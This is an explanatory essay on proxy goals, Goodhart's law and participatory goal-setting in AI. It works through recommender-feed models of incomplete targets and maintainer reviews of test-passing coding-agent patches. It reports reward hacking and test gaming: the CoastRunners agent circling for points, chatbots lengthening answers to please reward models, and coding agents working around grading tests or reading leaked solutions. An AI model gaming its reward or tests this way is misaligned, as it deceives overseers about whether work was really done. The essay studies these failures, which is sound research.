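# Proxy goals in optimising AI systems, and whether setting goals with the people affected reduces their failures

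## Proxies, optimisation and the people affected

Most AI systems work by optimisation, which means they search for behaviour that raises a number their makers have chosen. The number may be a game score, a count of clicks, a test result or a rating. It nearly always stands in for something harder to measure, such as a useful article or a healthy patient. When the search is strong, the number can keep rising while the thing people wanted stays the same or gets worse. One proposed remedy is to give the people a system affects a say in what it optimises.

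OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives a small example of the problem from the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing, and they trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring reward. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

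Finishing the race was the *intended goal*, the outcome people want from a system, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The score was the *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for higher values of its proxy, or how hard its makers train it towards them. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy rises but results on the intended goal stay the same or get worse. A *superficial success feature* is a property that makes a result look successful to whoever or whatever judges it, without making it successful. In the lagoon, that property was the steady stream of toppled targets, which earned the same points as targets hit on the way to the finish and gave the boat a higher score than its human rivals.

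DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as "shaping" rewards, small rewards given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and warns that they can change which behaviour is best. Points for net progress along the course would cancel out over a closed loop, so circling would earn nothing. Points per target do not cancel, so circling could raise the score without any malfunction. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.

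Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. This is plausible here because the researchers agreed on what they wanted and could easily see that the boat was not doing it. Outside video games, both conditions are seldom met at once.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975. Central banks in several countries had set targets for monetary quantities that moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge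 for AI*, point out that deep learning meets this condition by definition, because training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a loss function.

Strathern's wording is a little too strong. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which gave proxy failure its name, argues that selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse, but that the failure is often only partial. How bad it gets depends on the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often operate together.

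*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get a tall team with some poor players in it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure M as the goal G plus a random error:

M = G + error

A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky error. If goal and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then on average half of any candidate's lead over the mean M is luck. The coach can correct for this by marking extreme scores down, and still does better by picking higher scores than lower ones. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore objects that this is ordinary, unavoidable error and beside the point of Goodhart's law.

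The objection holds when the error is normally distributed but fails for some other distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with different error distributions. With normally distributed error, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that a few errors are enormous, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores. Stronger selection then favours the options with the largest errors. A proxy can therefore track its goal well over ordinary options but be badly misleading among the top-scoring ones, which are the ones an optimiser selects.

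*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy goes outside the range in which anyone has checked it. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was designed for and too low above that, so a person who learned on ordinary days how its readings relate to damage will underestimate a storm. Strong optimisation similarly moves a system into conditions where the proxy is untested. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

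In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Grades normally go with learning, but a teacher who alters the grades adds no learning and makes them unreliable evidence of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel for AI. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that predicts human ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A chatbot trained to maximise those scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

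*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. When the French government of colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, tailless rats soon appeared in the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza recounts this in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). In AI, the second party can be the system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy. That limit no longer holds, since coding agents now work around the tests used to grade them.

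### Two faults in a target

In the 2000s, England's health service gave hospitals a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a case study by Bevan and Hood, describe how hospitals responded. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. Some made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

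The cancelled operations are a sign of an *incomplete target*. Patients needed those operations, but the waiting-time figure didn't count them, and staff moved elsewhere. Anything people value that the proxy leaves out is an *unmentioned attribute*. The stretchers in the hallway are a sign of an *exploited check*. Short waits were a sensible aim, but hospitals met the rule for recording them without giving patients what the rule was for.

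The boat's target was incomplete because its score did not include finishing the course. If the score had counted finishes and the agent had learned to trigger the finish line without sailing the course, the fault would have been in how finishing was checked. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an academic example of an incomplete target, in which a university department maximises its publication count and floods journals with variations on one paper, because the count leaves out originality and significance. Neth also discusses a proof that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete goal does harm rather than just failing to help.

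Some cases have both faults. According to Thomas and Uminsky, essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states scored sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, but could not judge creativity. It gave high marks to gibberish full of sophisticated words. It also gave essays by students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, perhaps because the students had memorised chunks of text.

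The two faults need different repairs. People who know what a target leaves out can say so, and the designers can add it or at least monitor it. That would not fix an exploited check. Patients in the ambulance queue did not object to the aim of short waits, so asking them again what they valued would have produced the same target, but they did know that the official figure was wrong.

### The proposal and its reasons

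In 2020 Thomas and Uminsky recommended using several metrics together, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, especially those most affected by the system. The journal version, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022), also recommends external audits of algorithms.

Gaming several metrics at once is harder than gaming one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and instead used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But Neth observes that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure, and Braganza describes a "proxy treadmill" in which each newly discovered harm leads to another indicator and more paperwork. Qualitative accounts help people discover these harms in the first place, since designers cannot know in advance everything users will experience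 and so cannot know what to count.

The argument for involving the people most affected also starts from what designers don't know. Drawing on an ethics toolkit from the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University, Thomas and Uminsky ask whose interests and values designers have assumed without consulting anyone. They want stakeholders involved when designers first develop a metric, in addition to any later explanation of it. In an earlier blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), Thomas wrote that most teachers could surely have foreseen the damage from judging teachers mainly by their pupils' standardised test scores.

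Thomas and Uminsky add an argument about incentives, which they take from Tom Slee. People respond to an algorithm that judges them, and it then stops working as its makers intended. Its owner then needs rules that limit how people may respond. Those rules embody value judgements and restrict users, but the owner has commercial reasons to write them badly, so outsiders should help write them. This argument supports involving independent people more clearly than it supports involving the people affected. For Facebook's News Feed, Slee suggested journalists who were not tempted by the company's financial incentives, and they need not be people the feed affects.

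These reasons are plausible, but the paper's case studies only document harm from metrics. None tests whether consulting the people affected would have prevented it. The remark about teachers also has the benefit of hindsight. Still, the recommendation has spread. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a study of the algorithmic auditing field, recommends that audits directly involve the people most likely to suffer harm. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, goes further and argues that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment, not only report harm later.

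### Four kinds of participation

*Affected people* are those who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it, design it or pay for it. *Collaborative goal-setting* is any procedure in which they help choose, correct or veto what the system optimises. This term covers four rather different requests.

An organisation can ask the people affected what matters to them. They need no technical knowledge to answer, and their answers can show what a target leaves out. A patient whose hernia operation was cancelled, for example, would have mentioned the cancellation. The designers still have to turn the answers into something the system can use, and they may find no way to express them as numbers.

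People can also help to choose the measure, using their knowledge of how the work gets done and how someone might fake it. A paramedic could have warned about the ambulance queue, and a teacher knows which scores a school can inflate. Helping to choose the measure can therefore address checks that are exploited as well as concerns that are left out, but it takes more time and more familiarity with the system than listing concerns does.

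A third possibility is to have people rate results, as Clark and Amodei proposed for the boat. Raters can recognise a bad outcome that they could not have specified beforehand. But once a system trains on their ratings, the ratings become a proxy too, and the system can score well with results that raters like but that are only superficially good. Thomas and Uminsky mention the concern that an algorithm could learn to give people appealing explanations instead of accurate ones.

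Finally, people can have the power to stop the system or have it revised. Neth discusses a cautious strategy of this type, which is to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, not measuring the true goal. Affected people will often be well placed to know that, as the English patients were. Neth concedes that the strategy does not guarantee improvement, since things may get worse from the first step, and that institutions may have legal or other reasons to carry on with a failing proxy. Patients who can report a decline but cannot stop the system depend on someone else to act.

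### Whose goal it is

All this assumes that a better-informed designer would want to fix the target, but the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, may not want it fixed. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

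In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of it and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but only in the first would users have given Mark a reason to act by telling him what was happening. In the second he already knew, so only a veto, a regulator or some other form of power over him could make a difference. The people affected can supply information by naming what matters to them and rating results, but whether this changes the system depends on who has the power to revise it.

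The people affected may also disagree among themselves. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person decide, turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for a group. They settle for a partial ranking, in which a society may prefer option A to both B and C but have no settled view on B against C. Larger groups will usually agree on less. On this account, consultation can rule out some targets without picking one. Leaving the choice to a well-meaning operator is also dangerous, because an altruist who misreads what society wants and faces no democratic check becomes what they call a "dictator".

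Any attempt at collaborative goal-setting therefore raises four questions: what stood in for the intended goal, what looked like success, what the affected people could say and what they could change, and what anyone measured afterwards besides the proxy.

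## A mathematical model of an incomplete goal

An incomplete target does not always do harm. A school that judges itself by test results alone may still teach well, as long as raising the results does not use up time that pupils need for something else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources mathematically. It proves when optimising an incomplete target must eventually hurt the principal, and shows how revising the target along the way could prevent the damage.

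### A feed with four attributes

Their example is a recommender system, software that chooses which videos, articles or posts a person sees. The designer cares about four attributes of the feed: advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement with it (B), the diversity of its content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The overall value of the feed, its *utility*, is the sum:

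U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the four attributes compete. The model represents this with a budget:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last, because the amounts are squared. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the budget, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. An even split is therefore best, giving 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20.

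Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers in the example tell the system to maximise A + B, which leaves attributes C and D unmentioned.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts with A = 2, B = 4, C = 5 and D = 7. This resembles a chronological feed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine as high in diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 94, which is within the budget, and utility is 18. A system that maximises A + B will end with A and B at 7.07 each (the square root of 50) and C and D at 0. This raises the proxy from 6 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 18 to 14.1.

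The fall may come late. The model does not fix the route that the system takes, but the table gives one possible route.

| State of the feed (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 5, 7) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| (6.8, 6.8, 2, 2) | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this route, the proxy first leads the feed to the best state it can reach. Designers who checked the results at that point would have good reason to trust A + B. The proxy then keeps rising as before, so they could not find the turning point by watching the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve of the same shape for their own version of the feed, and find an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen. Researchers have since measured similar curves when training chatbots against models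 of human approval.

Suppose that users persuade the designers to add well-being to the target. A system that maximises A + B + D ends with 5.77 of each and no diversity, for a utility of 17.3. The loss relative to the start shrinks from 3.9 to 0.7, but the feed is still worse than if nobody had optimised it. Only a target with all four attributes brings the utility to 20. In general, a target with J of the four attributes leads to a utility of 10 × √J, which is 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20 for J = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

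### Why unmentioned attributes fall

The general model allows any number of attributes and any proxy that covers only some of them. Increasing any attribute must raise utility and use more of the budget. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system moves continuously through states within the budget and eventually raises the proxy to the highest value the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system works, so their results do not depend on a particular algorithm.

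Their Theorem 1 shows that if the system settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the target names. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have settled.

In the feed example, the budget is fully spent at (7, 7, 1, 1) and utility is 16. Cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of budget, which raises revenue from 7 to 7.07. The proxy rises by 0.07 and utility falls by 0.93. A system that optimises A + B will make this trade because diversity has no weight in its target.

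Theorem 1 does not imply that the final state is bad, because the floors may be tolerable or the unmentioned attributes may matter little. Theorem 2 is about harm and has two conditions.

One condition is *compactness*. For any utility level u, the set of states that fit the budget and have a utility of at least u must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity. Continuing to change the world in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the budget or bring utility below u. Neth gives an example in which this fails, with a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a utility of x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the trade always raises utility. A system that maximises y alone also maximises utility, and the incomplete target does no harm. Compactness is more likely when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses more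 of the budget than the one before.

The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. By Theorem 2, if compactness holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it leaves out and any utility level u, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed.

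The feed cannot show unlimited harm of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares fits their assumptions only while the attributes are 0 or more. Taking well-being from 0 to −3 would use up 9 units of the budget instead of freeing any, so the system would have no reason to do it. An example of Neth's works better here. It has two features, x and y, which he calls happiness and beauty. Utility is x + y, the target is x alone, and the budget is:

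2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If y cannot fall below 0, the system ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. If y can fall to −100, the system lowers it that far because this frees enough of the budget to raise x to 4.32. Utility is then −95.7, since the system has given up 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 on its proxy. The harm an incomplete target can do therefore depends heavily on how bad the things it leaves out can get.

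### Revising the proxy as the world changes

One of the two repairs Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the system leave all unmentioned attributes unchanged. With diversity fixed at 5 and well-being at 7, revenue and engagement quality can rise to 3.6 each, and utility reaches 19.2. The system can do no harm under this rule, since any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But it would have to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to build.

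The other repair is interactive. The designers return at regular intervals, look at the state of the world, and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. These visits alone guarantee nothing, because between two of them the system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers could rule this out only by switching it off at once. The model therefore also assumes that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the ones in its target.

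The designers then need to know which attributes to name at each visit. For this Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (utility gained per unit of the attribute) ÷ (budget used per unit of the attribute)

An attribute's sensitivity measures how much utility would rise if the system spent a little more of the budget on that attribute. In the feed, one more unit of any attribute adds one unit of utility. An attribute with value s uses s² of the budget, and the slope of s² is 2s. Its sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is highest when s is lowest.

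At the start, (2, 4, 5, 7), the sensitivities are 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement quality, 0.10 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. Under Theorem 3, the designers should include the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the proxy, as many as it can hold. Close to the current state, any efficient rise in that proxy also raises utility, because the system is moving resources from where they do less good to where they do more. With room for two attributes, the right proxy at the start is A + B, though it ruins the feed if nobody changes it. By (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), the sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality have fallen to 0.08 and those of diversity and well-being have risen to 0.17, so the designers should already have switched to C + D.

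The guarantee covers only a limited region around the current state, because sensitivities change as the attributes change. The designers must return before the system leaves that region. If the system moves at a speed of at most ε and the designers return at intervals of δ, it can travel at most ε × δ between visits, so that distance must be small enough to keep it inside the region.

Suppose the feed moves along the route in the table at one unit of distance a week. It reaches its best state in just under four weeks and its final state in just under twelve. Designers who review it monthly find it close to 20 and can change the target in time. If they review it quarterly, they find it at 14.1. A system that covered the whole route in one day would need its first review within about eight hours. The designers know their own values equally well in all these cases, and only the timing changes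 the results. If asked only once, at the start, they would have answered A + B, which was correct at the time.

Theorem 3 guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. With a two-attribute target, it no longer guarantees improvement once the three scarcest attributes are equal, for example at about (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.3), where utility is 19.8. To reach the maximum of 20, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two repairs. At each visit the designers name only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one for the other while holding the rest constant. Any interactive scheme also requires a system that does not obstruct people who want to change its target.

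A more recent model supports the case against fixed targets. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a target must contain to be safe if a designer sets it once, before the system has learned how its environment works. The designer has to identify a long list of acceptable outcomes, because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, the list could include millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe.

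The proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes together and argue that the list would still be very long. They also prove that optimising a target that contains very little information can be better than not optimising at all, provided the system does not optimise it too hard. They leave open whether continual revision would prevent catastrophe, so their work is a stronger case against fixed targets than for revised ones.

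### When optimisation leaves people worse off

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that Theorem 2 explains proxy failure. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and in a real case they may not be. In his two-feature example, with floors of 0, the system always ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. With the same target, budget and values, utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

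He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If things cannot get worse than a certain level, every feasible state is at least that good, including states in which some attribute is arbitrarily low. These states form an unbounded set, so compactness fails. Yet proxy failure plainly does not require that things can get infinitely bad. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness now fails, but a system that maximises x ends in the same corner as before.

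He proposes two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, if the system converges, all unmentioned attributes end at their minimums, so it has not reached a state with the highest utility.

*Actual Balance* holds if some attribute the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

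In the two-feature example, the best state with y at 0 has a utility of 4.25. A start of (3, 3) has a higher utility, so it satisfies Actual Balance, but a start of (2, 2) does not. Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best state has plenty of both features, with x and y at about 3.32. In the feed, the best state with any single attribute at 0 has a utility of 17.3. The feed starts with a higher utility, 18, so Actual Balance holds whichever attributes the designers leave out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A feed that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), with a utility of 16, fails it for a single missing attribute, yet optimising A + B still lowers that feed's utility to 14.1.

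Actual Balance seems the more useful condition in practice, because it concerns how well things are going now rather than how bad they could get in theory. A crude target may improve a service that is failing in every respect, but it can do more harm to one that already balances many needs. Neth compares this to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why it is there. His results, like Theorem 1, concern the long run and do not establish how soon the decline begins.

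Neth also measures the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible utility and the utility that the proxy leads to, which for A + B in the feed is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. It is the most utility worth giving up to find out and optimise what really matters. *Actual proxy loss* is how far utility falls from its starting level, here 18 − 14.1 = 3.9. By the same arithmetic, consulting users is worth 3.2 if they point out that well-being is missing and the designers can measure it, because the feed then ends at 17.3 instead of 14.1.

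### What revision requires people to know

Neth criticises the interactive remedy for assuming that the designers can measure well-being. People use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about. Designers would hardly need a proxy if they could do what the version of the remedy that reaches the best outcome requires: measure any attribute that becomes important, know how sensitive utility is to each one, and keep the unmentioned attributes constant.

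This is a strong objection to the version that guarantees the best outcome. It is weaker against the version that guarantees only improvement, which does not require the system to hold anything constant. To choose the attributes for that version, the designers need only a ranking by current sensitivity. People can often say what they are short of without having a scale for it. Users of the feed at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) could report that they kept seeing the same material and that discussions had turned unpleasant. The designers would have to supply the amount of resources needed to improve each attribute, which users are less likely to know.

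Once well-being is near the top of the ranking, someone must still find a number for it, because a system cannot optimise a complaint directly. That number will be another proxy, and the system may find ways to raise it without improving well-being. The model describes incomplete targets but not exploited checks like this one, because it assumes that the system measures every named attribute perfectly.

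Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to make the search for measures manageable for non-experts. A person lists the aims of a task and asks why each one matters until only basic aims remain, then looks for something measurable to represent each one. For a car journey, "avoid tolls" becomes lower cost, and "drive smoothly" becomes less discomfort, represented by a passenger's satisfaction rating. The person then compares pairs of imaginary trips and says which is better. Each answer rules out some possible weights for time, cost and comfort, so the person never has to state the weights.

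The method needs a measurable stand-in for every basic aim. If an aim has none, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into more concrete parts or redefining it. But redefining an aim to make it measurable may produce the same kind of incomplete target that caused the problem. Shi and Knox describe the procedure and its theory but do not test it on users.

Neth's own fallback is to stop when things get worse. On the route in the table, this rule would halt the feed just after it passed 20, without anyone having to measure diversity or calculate a sensitivity. But he notes that the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. If the feed moved one unit of distance a week and evidence of the decline reached the designers four weeks late, utility would already have dropped to 18.4 and most of the gain would be gone. The limit on speed applies to this rule too, because reports have to arrive faster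 than the system does its damage.

People may also misjudge why well-being changed. A natural disaster might lower well-being in an online community, and designers who followed the rule would then stop a feed that was helping. Good news from elsewhere could also hide the harm that a system was doing. The rule also depends on the system allowing people to switch it off. Neth thinks this is probably easier to arrange than a perfect proxy for every state of the world, which seems right.

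His rule offers weaker guarantees than the scheme of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but it relies on knowledge that people are more likely to have.

### Whether there is a true goal to miss

The model assumes that a true utility function exists and that a proxy can fall short of it. The psychologist Fernández-Dols (2024) rejects this view for most real goals in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues that named proxy failure. He argues that goals such as a good education are abstract and have several meanings, while a measure is supposed to have only one. He concludes that proxies are usually "impossible translations" and that it is a mistake to classify them as successes or failures. In his view, whether a proxy appears to succeed depends on how willing a society is to keep up the illusion that it has achieved the goal.

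If he is right, there is no correct target, so the problem with A + B is not that it lacks two terms. Adding well-being would replace one arbitrary translation with another, and consulting users would bring designers no closer to a correct target.

John and colleagues had already granted that goals such as social welfare and scientific progress are hard to define precisely. In their reply to commentators, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) still maintained that the many cases reflect the same core phenomenon. Neth does not discuss Fernández-Dols, but his paper contains a more precise reply, that proxy failure does not require translating the goal exactly into numbers.

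His argument depends on how much information about utility each condition requires. Compactness requires a scale like those for temperature, where only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, which may leave some pairs unranked. Minimal Balance requires even less, only which outcomes are best. Someone may think it absurd to score a community's well-being at 7 and still be sure that a feed with no diversity and no well-being is worse than the one they had before. If they would say the same of every feasible state in which well-being is at its minimum, Actual Balance holds, and optimising A + B will eventually make things worse by their own judgement.

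This answers the claim that abstract goals have no exact numerical equivalent, but it does not fully answer the claim that they have several meanings. If well-being means calm to one user and lively argument to another, there are two orderings, and a change to the feed may be a failure by one and a success by the other. Neth's conclusion still holds wherever the orderings agree. People are more likely to agree on which outcomes are bad, such as a feed stripped of everything but revenue and engagement, than on which feed would be best. They may therefore be able to agree on when to stop optimising even if they cannot agree on what to aim for.

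### One principal, many people

The model has a single principal, whose utility function already specifies how much diversity a unit of revenue is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Neth points out that if the attributes stand for the well-being of different people, the utility function presupposes a particular way of comparing one person's well-being with another's.

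When the feed moves from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), the sum of the attributes falls from 20 to 14.1. A company that cares only about revenue has no reason to go back, because revenue has risen from 5 to 7.1, while users who care only about well-being have lost all of it. The theorems apply to any utility function that meets their assumptions, so they give no basis for deciding whose judgement should count or how much.

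Neth brings the model closer to the question of participation by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, with a proxy that represents only some of them. Minimal Balance then means that the best bargain would not leave all the unrepresented people at the bare minimum. On this reading, the people the target omits lose out when it is achieved, which is a reason to include them. But the comparison does not settle how much weight each person should have once everyone is included. That requires a separate procedure, such as the one a food charity used to combine its stakeholders' rankings.

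## Software agents graded by tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. Given a bug report, it searches the code, changes some of it and submits the changes as a *patch*. A grading program then runs tests, each of which gives the patched code a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The agent scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

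SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The programmers who originally fixed those problems wrote its tests. AI companies also use tests to train agents. The agent attempts many tasks, a program grades each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to passes more frequent. Tests suit this training because they run quickly and nobody has to read the code.

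The intended goal is software that works and that people can keep maintaining, and the proxy is passing the tests. Passing is usually good evidence that the goal has been met, but it can become a superficial success feature through either of the two faults seen in the hospital target. The target may be incomplete because the tests leave out something the project needs, or the agent may exploit the tests by passing them without solving the problem.

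A failed test can also mislead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change. Such tests can reject a different solution that is just as good.

### What maintainers turn down

*Maintainers* are the programmers who decide which patches enter a project. They are also among the people affected by those patches, because they fix the bugs that turn up later and build new features on the same code. Comparing their decisions with test results is one way to measure the gap between the goal and the proxy.

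*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a small comparison of this kind. METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests in 38 per cent of runs. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to *merge* (add to the project) as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one.

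In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text containing emoji. Its version passed all 26 tests and did the same job as the human version. But it was longer, did not use a function the project already had for part of the work, and lacked adequate tests or documentation.

The agent could not see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online. The shortcomings in these patches therefore came mostly from an incomplete target rather than from the agent exploiting the grading. METR warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the sample was small. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects.

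METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch, and "main" is the official version of the code.) Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from, though it concedes that they could have guessed from the style or recognised the human patches.

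The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, which suggests that such decisions vary considerably. METR therefore expressed its results as a share of this human baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. After allowing for the variation in maintainers' decisions, METR concludes that they would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

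Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others were objectively faulty because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

The comparison disadvantages the agents in one respect, because they had a single attempt while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining quality problems, and newer models may do better anyway. The comparison favours the agents in another respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR also found signs that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores. This difference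 shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, so the evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

In ordinary work, maintainers can reject any patch, but they do so after the agent has been trained. Their rejections change what developers optimise the agent for only if the developers collect them and build them into the score. METR recorded the maintainers' reasons but did not train an agent on them, so it measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers without testing a way to close it.

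### Passes without solutions

Tasks with automatic grading often contain mistakes that let an agent pass without doing the work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI system of that name, describes 305 fixes that the developers made across 114 collections of tasks during training. They also changed the software that ran the tasks. They had audited the tasks beforehand, but they regard training as the real test, because by then increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward. Some tasks had left the correct solution where the agent could read it. Others gave the agent no fair chance, for example because they had no problem statement.

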